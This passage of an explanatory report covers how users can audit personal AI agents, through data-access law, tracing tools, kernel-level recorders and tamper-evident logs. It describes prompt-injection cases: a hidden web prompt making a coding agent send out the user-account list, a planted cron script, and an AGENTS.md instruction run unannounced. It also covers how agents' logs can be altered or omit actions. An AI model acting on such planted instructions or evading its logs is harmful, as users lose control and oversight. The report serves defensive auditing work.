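The second case, *Pankki S* (2023), was about access logs. A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that other employees had looked up his customer data, and he wanted to know who, when and why. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups. He was entitled to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the employees' own rights did not outweigh that need.

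By analogy, a user could ask a provider when its agent opened their mailbox and for what purpose. I don't see anything in the ruling's reasoning that would exempt software, but a provider could argue that an agent acting for its user differs from a bank employee looking at a customer's file.

The right covers only personal data that the company holds, so Anna can't use it to get a log that nobody kept. The company may withhold parts that would harm other people's rights, such as private details in Tom's emails. If it deletes some records after 30 days, they may be gone before it answers, so it is best to ask soon after the event. Anna also can't easily tell whether the response is complete, but she can complain to a data protection authority, which has investigative powers that she lacks.

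A local agent's data is already on the user's machine, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household use. A request to the model's supplier can return only what that company kept. Employees who use a workplace agent will usually have to ask their employer, which decides how the agent uses their data.

Article 20 adds a right to data portability. When processing is automated and relies on consent or a contract, users can get a machine-readable copy of the data they provided. European regulators interpret provided data to include records of how someone used a service, such as an activity history, but not conclusions the company drew from them. Anna could use Article 20 to get an email she wrote, but she would have to use Article 15 to request a preference that the model inferred.

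The UK GDPR keeps nearly the same right of access, but under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. A request for one night's tool calls is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for everything the agent has ever done.

### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives users access to data from connected products, such as thermostats, cars and smart speakers. It also covers virtual assistants, but only when they interact with a connected product or a related service. Data about Alexa+ turning down the heating at night can therefore fall under the Act, but data about it booking a dentist's appointment through a website probably doesn't.

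Where the Act applies, it goes further than the GDPR in some ways. It covers non-personal data, and it lets users have the data sent directly to someone else, such as a technician investigating the agent for them. Connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to their data by design, where this is relevant and technically feasible. The Act exempts many small manufacturers from these duties.

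### The United States

The United States has no general federal right of access like the GDPR's, but some older federal rules help. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, requires banks to provide statements that list each transfer. These statements will include an agent's payments but won't show that an agent made them. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, could also treat a provider's claim as deceptive if it advertised a complete history of its agent's actions and left some out. That reasoning doesn't cover a provider that promises no history.

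The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask larger companies for the specific pieces of personal information collected about them, including inferences used to build a profile. Companies have 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45 days. Many other states have similar laws with different thresholds and exceptions. Like the GDPR, these laws give people a right to existing data but don't require companies to log each tool call.

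California's new rules on automated decisions have limited relevance to personal agents. They are aimed at companies making decisions about consumers, rather than at an agent doing something like rearranging its own user's calendar. From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, must explain how they use it if asked.

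### Official guidance on agents

Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents, mostly for organizations. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI. It covers likely developments and their risks, and stresses that organizations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. The report is an early view and creates no new duties, but companies will find it harder to blame a privacy breach on an agent's autonomy.

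Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* the same month. Under this voluntary framework, organizations should limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, keep people accountable, monitor the agent after deployment, and give end users the information they need to use it responsibly. The last point is the closest to a consumer's concerns, although a record of what an agent did is harder to provide than a description of its abilities.

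In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing a project on how to identify agents, authorize their actions and audit them afterwards. The project focuses on agents inside organizations, where an administrator can assign each one an identity and collect its records. A person who installs an agent at home has no such administrator.

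## What can developers' tracing tools see?

Developers already use tracing tools to record their agents' work in detail, so that when an agent gives a wrong answer or runs up a large bill, they can find the step responsible. These tools are the closest thing in everyday use to the activity log in Anna's example. Most of them run inside the agent's software. Some newer research tools run in the operating system underneath it, where they can also capture what the agent's scripts do.

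### Traces and spans

A trace is the record of one piece of work, such as a heartbeat, divided into timed steps called spans. Each span has a name, a start and end time, named fields, and an error status if the step failed. Every span except the outermost also has a parent, the larger step it belongs to, so the spans form a tree.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives tracing data a common format, so that one company's tool can read another's traces. Its conventions for generative AI set the field names for model calls, tool calls and agent runs.

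At 01:00 Anna's agent found no new mail and no clashes in her calendar. It made three model calls and two tool calls, so a trace of the run would have six spans (the times, tool names and token counts are invented):

```
invoke_agent anna-assistant         0.0–9.6 s
├─ chat example-model               0.1–3.0 s   3,940 tokens
├─ execute_tool list_unread_mail    3.0–3.6 s
├─ chat example-model               3.6–6.2 s   4,005 tokens
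├─ execute_tool read_calendar       6.2–6.9 s
└─ chat example-model               6.9–9.5 s   4,055 tokens
```

These are the main fields for each kind of span:

| Span | Usually recorded | Recorded only if switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | `gen_ai.operation.name` = invoke_agent; `gen_ai.agent.name` = anna-assistant; `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`; `gen_ai.input.messages`; `gen_ai.output.messages` |
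| First model call | `gen_ai.operation.name` = chat; `gen_ai.provider.name`; `gen_ai.request.model` = example-model; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` = 3900; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` = 40 | The same three fields |
| First tool call | `gen_ai.operation.name` = execute_tool; `gen_ai.tool.name` = list_unread_mail; `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`; `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

### What a standard trace leaves out

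The right-hand column contains most of what Anna would want to know. Without it, a trace of her 05:00 run would show that the agent called a tool for sending email and that the call succeeded, but not that the email went to Tom Reed or what it said. It would show a call to the memory tool, but not the preference the agent stored. The twelve emails the agent read would appear as twelve nearly identical spans.

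OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives reasons for not recording prompts and outputs by default. They are often large and sensitive, they are expensive to store, and the engineers who maintain a service may have no legitimate reason to read its users' data. Developers who want the content can put it in the trace itself, or store it separately and record only a reference in the trace. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) names the setting that controls content capture, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, which defaults to `NO_CONTENT`.

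The default makes sense for a company that holds traces from thousands of customers. Separate storage would work better for a record that Anna keeps about her own agent, because a helper could read the spans without being able to open her mail.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of field names from before the conventions moved, has no fields for some of the facts Anna needs: what triggered a run, which permission a call used, whether the user approved the call and how to undo it. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

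A busy service may also keep only a sample of its traces. Holloran explains that some fields must be available when a span starts because the sampling software uses them to decide whether to keep the trace. A sample is good enough for measuring average response times, but it may omit the one run that forwarded a message to a stranger. A personal agent produces little enough data to keep every trace.

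The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. `gen_ai.provider.name` has already replaced `gen_ai.system`. Developers can update a dashboard when this happens, but a user searching several years of records would need to know which version each record follows.

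Token counts can also mislead because providers calculate them differently. According to Holloran, OpenAI's input token count includes text cached from an earlier call, while Anthropic's main count excludes it. If software copies these counts unchanged, an Anthropic call that relies heavily on the cache appears to cost almost nothing compared with an identical OpenAI call. Heartbeats send much of the same text every time, so this could easily distort the cost shown in a personal agent's log.

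### What LangSmith and Langfuse add

LangSmith and Langfuse collect traces and let developers search them and open individual runs. LangChain's *Trace with Claude Managed Agents* also points LangSmith users to dashboards and alerts. Imoh (2026) explains in *What Is AI Observability?* that ordinary monitoring is not enough, because an AI feature can give a wrong answer while every service it depends on reports success. Developers therefore need to see the steps behind the answer.

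Anna's 05:00 run would look healthy on most dashboards. All 17 tool calls succeeded, none was especially slow, and the run cost 16 cents. An alert for errors or high costs would not go off. Someone would have to write a rule to catch the stored preference, such as an alert whenever the agent saves a fact that came from somebody other than Anna.

These tools depend on reports from the agent's framework, the software that runs the agent loop. Someone has to add reporting code to each framework and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the results.

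Even well-maintained reporting code records only what happens inside the framework. If Anna's agent runs a script, the trace has a span for the command but none for the websites the script contacts, because the script is a separate program. Likewise, according to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a command that the agent starts through the shell adds spans to the trace only if it produces them itself.

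A personal agent can use a shell command to do nearly anything that a dedicated tool can. If it has both an email tool and a shell, it can send mail through either, but only the email tool produces a span that is recognizable as an email. The agent may use the shell because a script is more convenient, without trying to hide anything.

### AgentSight: recording in the operating system

An ordinary program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's system calls and its exchanges with the model, then matches them to each other, without changing the agent's code.

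AgentSight relies on eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and can't corrupt memory. The technology is well established. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its own eBPF tool, which measures the speed and errors of running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

AgentSight captures exchanges with the model by attaching a probe to the encryption library on the user's machine. Traffic to a model provider is encrypted on the network, so the probe copies the text just before the library encrypts it and just after the library decrypts it. This gives AgentSight the full context sent to the model and the model's reply, including any tool calls.

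A second eBPF program records system calls such as opening a file, connecting to an address and starting a program. A computer makes many of these calls, most of them unrelated to the agent, so AgentSight tracks every process (a running program) that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and the kernel discards events from everything else.

AgentSight then has two streams of events and uses three clues to connect them:

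- **Ancestry:** the action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Timing:** the action followed a model reply within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the model's reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model's reply contains a command to run `fetch.py`. A fraction of a second later, the agent starts Python with `fetch.py` as its argument, so all three clues match. Python then connects to ten addresses. AgentSight records these connections because the Python process is a descendant of the agent, even though the agent's framework never reported them. If the script waits ten minutes before connecting, the timing clue no longer helps. If the model's reply didn't contain the addresses, the arguments don't help either, and only ancestry is left. Zheng and colleagues' claim that the three clues together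 definitively establish cause is too strong for a case like this.

Finally, AgentSight gives the matched events to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model describes what happened in plain language and gives a confidence score.

In the first of three test cases for AgentSight, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it read the computer's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the whole sequence from the web page to the outgoing connection. The second model flagged these actions as inconsistent with the stated task and rated an attack as highly likely.

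The other two cases involved wasted work. One agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and AgentSight identified the loop. It also recorded 3,153 events, after merging, from a team of six coding agents and found agents delaying each other by trying to use the same files.

The hidden-prompt case is good evidence that the method can capture a side action that a framework would miss. But it was a single attack that the researchers designed, and they do not report how often the second model flags harmless runs. At 48 heartbeats a day, even a 2% false alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a day, and most people would soon stop reading the alerts. The second model, like a model that writes a digest, is also vulnerable to hidden instructions in the text it reads.

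AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the agent's running time, which nobody would notice in a run at 05:00. The added time ranged from 0.4% to 4.9% across three programming tasks, each run three times with and without the tool.

### AgentLoupe: labels that stay with files

AgentSight can lose track of an action that happens later or outside the agent's family of processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cron job attack. An attacker gets an agent to write a malicious script and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, cron starts the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. By then the agent may have exited. Cron is not one of the agent's descendants, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's half-second window.

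AgentLoupe reads model traffic and system calls in much the same way as AgentSight, but it doesn't work out the connections afterwards. When it detects a new prompt to the model, it assigns a number to that interaction and attaches it to the process as a label. The label then spreads by fixed rules inside the kernel:

- A process passes its label to any process it starts.
- A process that writes a file leaves its label on the file.
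- A process that opens or runs a labelled file takes on the file's label.
- Labels also pass through network connections between processes.

In the cron attack, the agent's process labels the script with a number when writing it. When cron runs the script an hour later, the number passes to the new process and then to its network connection, so an auditor can trace the connection back to the model interaction that started the attack.

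Labels could spread until everything on the machine seems connected. For example, if every session reads the same memory file, all the sessions could end up in one huge chain. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent prompt a new number and recording a link to the old one. An auditor can still see that an old file influenced a new session, but the two remain separate.

Bao and colleagues tested the cron attack and a second case, in which an agent in one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. In a later session, a user made an ordinary request and the agent ran a command from that file without mentioning it. The command only printed "hacked". AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, and its analyst model correctly reported a planted instruction.

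The AGENTS.md case closely resembles the main risk with persistent memory. If an agent stores a false claim on Monday and acts on it on Friday, the two events look unrelated, but a label on the memory file would connect them. However, AgentLoupe labels whole files, so if one file holds three hundred facts about Anna, the label can show that the agent opened the file but not which fact it used. The agent's own software still has to track the provenance of each fact.

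No one has measured AgentLoupe's accuracy. Bao and colleagues write that its rates of false and missed links "remain unquantified" and that measuring them requires tests in which the correct links are known in advance. The confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90 in the two cases are the analyst model's own ratings of its findings. The two successful demonstrations show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work over months of ordinary use, with hundreds of files passing between sessions.

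The researchers did measure the cost, and ran AgentSight on the same machine for comparison. These are the average increases in completion time over five runs:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe with labels off | AgentLoupe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding a software project | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure must be chance variation, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. The labels clearly add some overhead, but 8% is acceptable for background work.

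AgentLoupe keeps its labels in tables in the kernel's memory. A restart normally clears these tables, and Bao and colleagues don't describe restoring the labels. This could be a bigger problem at home, where many people restart their laptops every week, than on a server, which can run for months.

### Could an ordinary user run these tools?

Very few people would install AgentSight or AgentLoupe. Both need Linux and administrator rights, and AgentLoupe needs a fairly recent kernel. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, where neither tool would work as published. Someone also has to attach the probe to the right encryption library for each agent, although Bao and colleagues say AgentLoupe can handle OpenClaw. The raw output is a list of processes, files and network addresses that most people couldn't interpret.

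A developer of a local agent could remove most of these obstacles. OpenClaw, for example, could come in a ready-made Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer that also runs on a Mac or a Windows PC) with the recorder installed. The recorder could add a line to Anna's morning digest when a script contacted an address that isn't in the activity log. A fixed rule is enough for that comparison, as it is for the rest of the digest.

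Privacy is a stronger objection. A recorder that copies everything sent to the model collects, unencrypted, every email the agent reads and any password that enters its context. AgentSight's filter at least leaves out programs unrelated to the agent, such as the browser Anna uses herself. But if the analyst model runs on another company's computers, each audit also gives that company this material. An attacker could also use the recorder as effective spyware. A home version should probably delete the text of the model traffic after a few days and keep only the list of programs, files and addresses.

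Neither tool can audit a hosted agent from the user's computer. OpenAI's dots run mainly on OpenAI's machines, under a kernel the user doesn't control. A recorder on Anna's laptop would capture her app exchanging messages with OpenAI, plus anything the dot did on the laptop.

Providers can export traces from hosted agents, and some already do for business customers. In October, Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its hosted agents to their own tracing tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). LangSmith can also trace these agents, but LangChain notes that it captures only top-level events, so its traces may omit much of the work done by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts.

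Generally, only developers and administrators can see traces. Anthropic restricts the trace view in its developer console to those two groups, according to the Japanese version of its session tracing page, *セッショントレーシング*. Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook can send an organization a trace of every user turn, but Anthropic offers this only to Enterprise customers and to organizations that run Claude through a cloud provider or their own gateway. Those traces include a span for each compaction. A similar span from Yue's agent could have shown when it compacted her conversation, and so when it probably lost her instruction to wait.

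Claude Code is an exception, because anyone who uses it can turn on its telemetry. Niemi reports on the software company Elastic's blog that the telemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless the user asks for them. It records whether the user approved each tool call or the software approved it automatically, which is part of the authority field in Anna's log. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, an organization's administrator controls the telemetry, which includes full details automatically. An employer can therefore receive a much more detailed record of an employee's agent than most people can get of their own.

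The recording technology exists, so offering consumers the same export would take some work, mainly to make it readable. OpenAI could run a kernel-level recorder on each dot's cloud computer and show the results in the activity view. The user would have a detailed record of what the dot's scripts did, but would have to trust OpenAI not to have left anything out.

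## How can a user know that a log has not been altered?

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if the software wrote an entry for everything the agent did. Cryptography can reveal almost any loss of integrity if someone keeps a small piece of evidence out of the attacker's reach, but it does much less to show that a log is complete.

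Careful reading does not reliably reveal alterations. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to each of 115 records from coding agents, such as removing a message or turning a failed test into a passed one. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%. The researchers had refined the changes until they were hard to spot, but anyone altering a real log would do the same.

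Three parties could alter a personal agent's log. The agent could change it if its file tools can access it, perhaps by accident while tidying a folder. Malware or an intruder could change it to hide a theft. With a hosted agent, the provider controls the log, the software that writes it and any keys, so a dishonest employee or a faulty update could change it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents can't tamper with, but a provider could still alter such logs.

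### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

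Take three calls from Anna's 05:00 run. Someone later rewrites the second entry to hide the stored preference. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters:

| Entry | Original text | Hash in the log | Text after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read calendar, Thursday | 4c1e | Read calendar, Thursday | 4c1e |
| 2 | Saved "Anna prefers meetings in the afternoon" | 9ab7 | Read memory | d203 |
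| 3 | Moved budget review to 15:00 | 71f0 | Moved budget review to 15:00 | e85c |

Anyone who recomputes the chain gets d203 for the second entry, not the 9ab7 recorded in the log. If the attacker replaces 9ab7 with d203, the third hash no longer matches. But the attacker can replace that hash too, which makes the chain consistent again.

Rebuilding a chain takes very little time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this kind for agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*, and their software needed about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, an attacker could rebuild a year of Anna's log, with 240 entries a day, in about four seconds. The only remaining evidence would be a checkpoint, which is a copy of the original last hash, 71f0, stored where the attacker couldn't change it.

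The researchers also tampered with simulated logs of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depends on it.

Only the holder of a private key can make a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But if the private key is on the same computer as the log, an intruder can alter the log and sign the new version. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries made before a break-in. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and erases the old one. Hash functions can't be run backwards, so someone who breaks in at 05:00 can't recover the key that protected an entry made at 01:00. A trusted second computer keeps the first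 key, from which it can compute all the others and check the log.

This doesn't stop the intruder from writing false entries after 05:00. It also doesn't protect against a provider that has had the first key from the start.

### Where to keep the checkpoint

For a local agent, the software could send the latest hash to Anna's phone with the morning digest. Email would be a worse choice because her agent may be able to delete the message. Timestamping services will also sign and date a hash without seeing the log.

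Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. They estimate that 1,000 checkpoints, enough for 100,000 entries, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures depend on assumed fees and exchange rates. On the cheaper network, a daily checkpoint would cost Anna about 84 cents a year, and a checkpoint after each of 48 daily heartbeats would cost about $40 a year. More frequent checkpoints leave an attacker fewer entries to rewrite.

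A blockchain is mainly useful when two sides in a dispute have no third party they both trust. If Anna only wants to know whether malware has edited her log, her phone is enough.

With a hosted agent, the checkpoint also has to be stored where the provider cannot tamper with it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, the user still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

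Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, suggests that the company running an agent sign a record of each important action and send it to an independent custodian. The custodian checks that the record continues the chain and returns a receipt. Important actions include payments, contracts and access to regulated data, and the proposal recommends adding anything else with visible outside consequences. Anna's stored preference had no such consequences when the agent saved it, so her record might not include it. Emirdag submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It was an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 15 October.

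### Proving one entry without showing the rest

At 240 tool calls a day, Anna's agent produces 14,400 entries in 60 days. Suppose her helper has the latest checkpoint and wants to verify only the entry for the email to Tom. With a hash chain, the helper may have to recompute thousands of links between that entry and the checkpoint.

A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then pairs up the results, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries:

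root = H( H(H(e_1), H(e_2)), H(H(e_3), H(e_4)) )

To prove that e_3 is in the log, the software supplies e_3, the hash of e_4, and the combined hash of the first pair. The helper computes the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. Anna's log has 14,400 entries, which is between 8,192 (2^13) and 16,384 (2^14), so the proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The helper doesn't see any of the other 14,399 entries.

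*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree for logs that keep growing. The log's operator can use it to prove that an entry is still there and that today's log contains an earlier version unchanged. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits per second, far more than a personal agent needs. Their design relies on auditors who keep asking for these proofs, because otherwise the operator can change the log without anyone noticing.

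A tamper-evident log can still let Anna permanently erase the text of a memory if the software builds the chain from a hash of each entry's content. The software can then erase the content and keep the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that works this way with encrypted content. Someone could still recover a short sentence from a plain hash by guessing the sentence, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. To prevent this, the software can add a random value to the text before hashing it, and erase that value along with the text.

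### Different logs for different people

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to protect web browsing. Many certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. If an authority issues a site's certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public certificate logs that anyone can audit or search for suspicious certificates. Browsers are meant to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives authorities a strong reason to submit the ones they issue.

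The operator of such a log could still keep two versions. Suppose a provider shows Anna a log that includes the email to Tom, and gives a court one that doesn't. Each version has a valid chain, tree and signature. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, checking a forked log by itself never revealed the fork, but comparing it with roots published earlier always did.

Anna and the court could discover the difference by comparing the roots they received. If the provider had signed both, the signatures would also prove that it was responsible. With Certificate Transparency, site owners, browser makers and researchers all look at the same logs, so they are likely to compare roots. A comparison is less likely for a personal agent's log, because it is private and normally only Anna sees hers.

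A provider could solve this by entering every user's daily root in one public log that independent organizations countersign. Anna's app and her helper's app could then check her log against the same public log. Nobody could tell from the roots what the agents did.

### Receipts from the services an agent uses

A checkpoint preserves whatever the agent's software wrote, true or false. The services the agent uses can provide their own evidence. For instance, when Anna's agent emails Tom, her mail provider could sign a receipt for the message.

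Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for such receipts called Sello. It works like this:

1. The agent contacts a service and presents its permission token, which contains Anna's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only Anna can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log.
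4. Anna searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither a hijacked agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key. On a laptop, creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it took about 0.28. These measurements used a simulated log and didn't include any real services.

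The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so Anna needs her own copy of the email to prove what it said. The public log could also return only ten of her twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The biggest obstacle is getting services to take part. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026 and admits that services have no built-in reason to join. Even with full adoption, no outside party could sign a receipt for the preference that Anna's agent stored in its own memory.

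*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a more general design. The user's software, the agent and the service would each keep a record, linked by a shared identifier. The service would record the request it received, not the agent's description of it. In one example, an assistant books a restaurant its user didn't expect. The booking service's record would help establish what the assistant had asked for. This was also an individual IETF draft, with an expiry date of 19 November, and it reports no measurements.

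A receipt's value as evidence depends on who signs it, as well as on whether it is signed. In aiAuthZ, a gateway between the agent and its tools issues receipts as QR codes. In tests, 94% of the codes still worked after people forwarded or otherwise handled the images, and no forgery made with a wrong key succeeded. But the gateway uses the same secret key to make and check the codes, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The receipts are therefore weak evidence against whoever runs the gateway.

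### Signed purchase mandates

Shops and banks have more reason to sign records, because a disputed order can cost them money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them a common format for agents' purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which proves to the shop that the agent may buy certain items, and a payment mandate, which proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

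Suppose Anna wants her agent to find running shoes overnight for no more than €120. A trusted screen, which a language model must not control, shows her these limits. Once she approves them, they become a signed "open" mandate that also contains the agent's public key.

At 05:00 the agent finds a pair for €110. The shop signs the order details, and the agent signs a "closed" mandate that includes a hash of them. The shop then uses ordinary code to check that the order is within Anna's limits, and returns a receipt. The payment side works in a similar way. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which adapts AP2 for a wider shopping protocol, requires the mandate to include the shop's signature. Nobody can later swap in a different order without invalidating the signature that covers it.

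If a charge of €190 appears on Anna's statement, the mandates and receipts can establish what she allowed, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. They are better evidence of the agent's authority than an entry in its own log. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how Anna can get them from the other parties.

The parties may also be less independent than they look. AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, and it accepts signatures from approved agent providers in place of the user's own. If Anna's provider runs both the agent and the trusted screen and signs for her, the mandate proves only that the provider says she agreed.

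### Hardware that proves which program ran

A provider could publish its logging software and then run a different version. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this. They are areas of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. When a program loads there, the system hashes it and can later sign a statement, called an attestation, that includes the hash. A user can compare this hash with that of the published program.

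Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud that was meant to prove that a published safety filter had processed an agent's reply. They changed the filter's code in 10 tests, the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time.

Replies and filter checks took 34% longer on average, which would hardly matter overnight, but the cost might. The setup required a server at $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for one that can run OpenClaw normally. For an agent that is always on, that is about $138 a month instead of $7.50.

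The same method could attest to a logger instead of a safety filter. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using it for the gateway that all tool calls have to pass through, though they have not built this. An outsider could then check that the published version of the gateway was running, which would make the log harder to bypass and so help somewhat with completeness.

Users would still have to trust the hardware or cloud company, which is Amazon in Jin and colleagues' case. A bug in the approved program could also let the agent bypass it and run commands. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an agent in such an environment can acquire new tools without anyone noticing, and that attesting to single runs doesn't produce an audit trail across several agents.

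### Events that never entered the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can expose a log that was false from the beginning. They added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and modified aider's software to write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the software had hashed the false record as it wrote it. A separate record kept outside the agent's software exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

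Gaps also occur without manipulation. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. The records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing calls that the model made, for this or a similar reason.

The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, and only three have an append-only log.

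*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better cryptography on the same log can't show whether the agent left an action out. On one possible night, Anna's agent sends two emails with her permission and logs both. On another, it sends and logs the same two emails, but also sends a third without permission and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and checkpoints. Any check that uses only the log must give the same answer for both nights, so it can't confirm that Anna approved every email the agent sent.

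Numbering the log entries lets a user detect a deleted entry by the gap it leaves, but not an action that was never logged, because that action never received a number.

In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, a company's agent has a signed and chained log that passes every check and records three external emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The agent might have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the software might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the same account. The agent's log can't show which of these happened, and without the gateway's record nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

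## How did researchers find out what smart-home devices send?

For years, researchers have studied smart speakers, televisions and doorbells by keeping independent records of their activity, much like the mail gateway's record of an agent's emails. These devices are the closest precedent for personal agents among consumer products, because they are always on, they handle private information, and their owners can't see how they work. But whatever they send to their makers has to cross the home network, where someone else can record it.

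### Recording traffic at the router

In *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019) studied 81 devices in two laboratories, in Boston and London. (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects that connect to the internet.) In each laboratory, a Linux computer took the place of the home router. All the devices' traffic passed through this computer, which saved each device's traffic in a separate file.

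The researchers then did one thing at a time, such as switching on a lamp, asking a speaker a question or walking past a camera, and labelled the traffic that followed. They ran 34,586 of these experiments. They repeated most of the automated ones at least 30 times, which helped separate the traffic an action caused from unrelated traffic, such as a device checking the time. They also left the devices alone for about eight hours a night for a week.

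A device normally looks up a server's name before contacting it, and that name usually identifies a company, so the researchers used these lookups to find out who received the traffic. If there was no lookup, they searched the start of the connection for a name. If they found none, they used the registered owner of the IP address.

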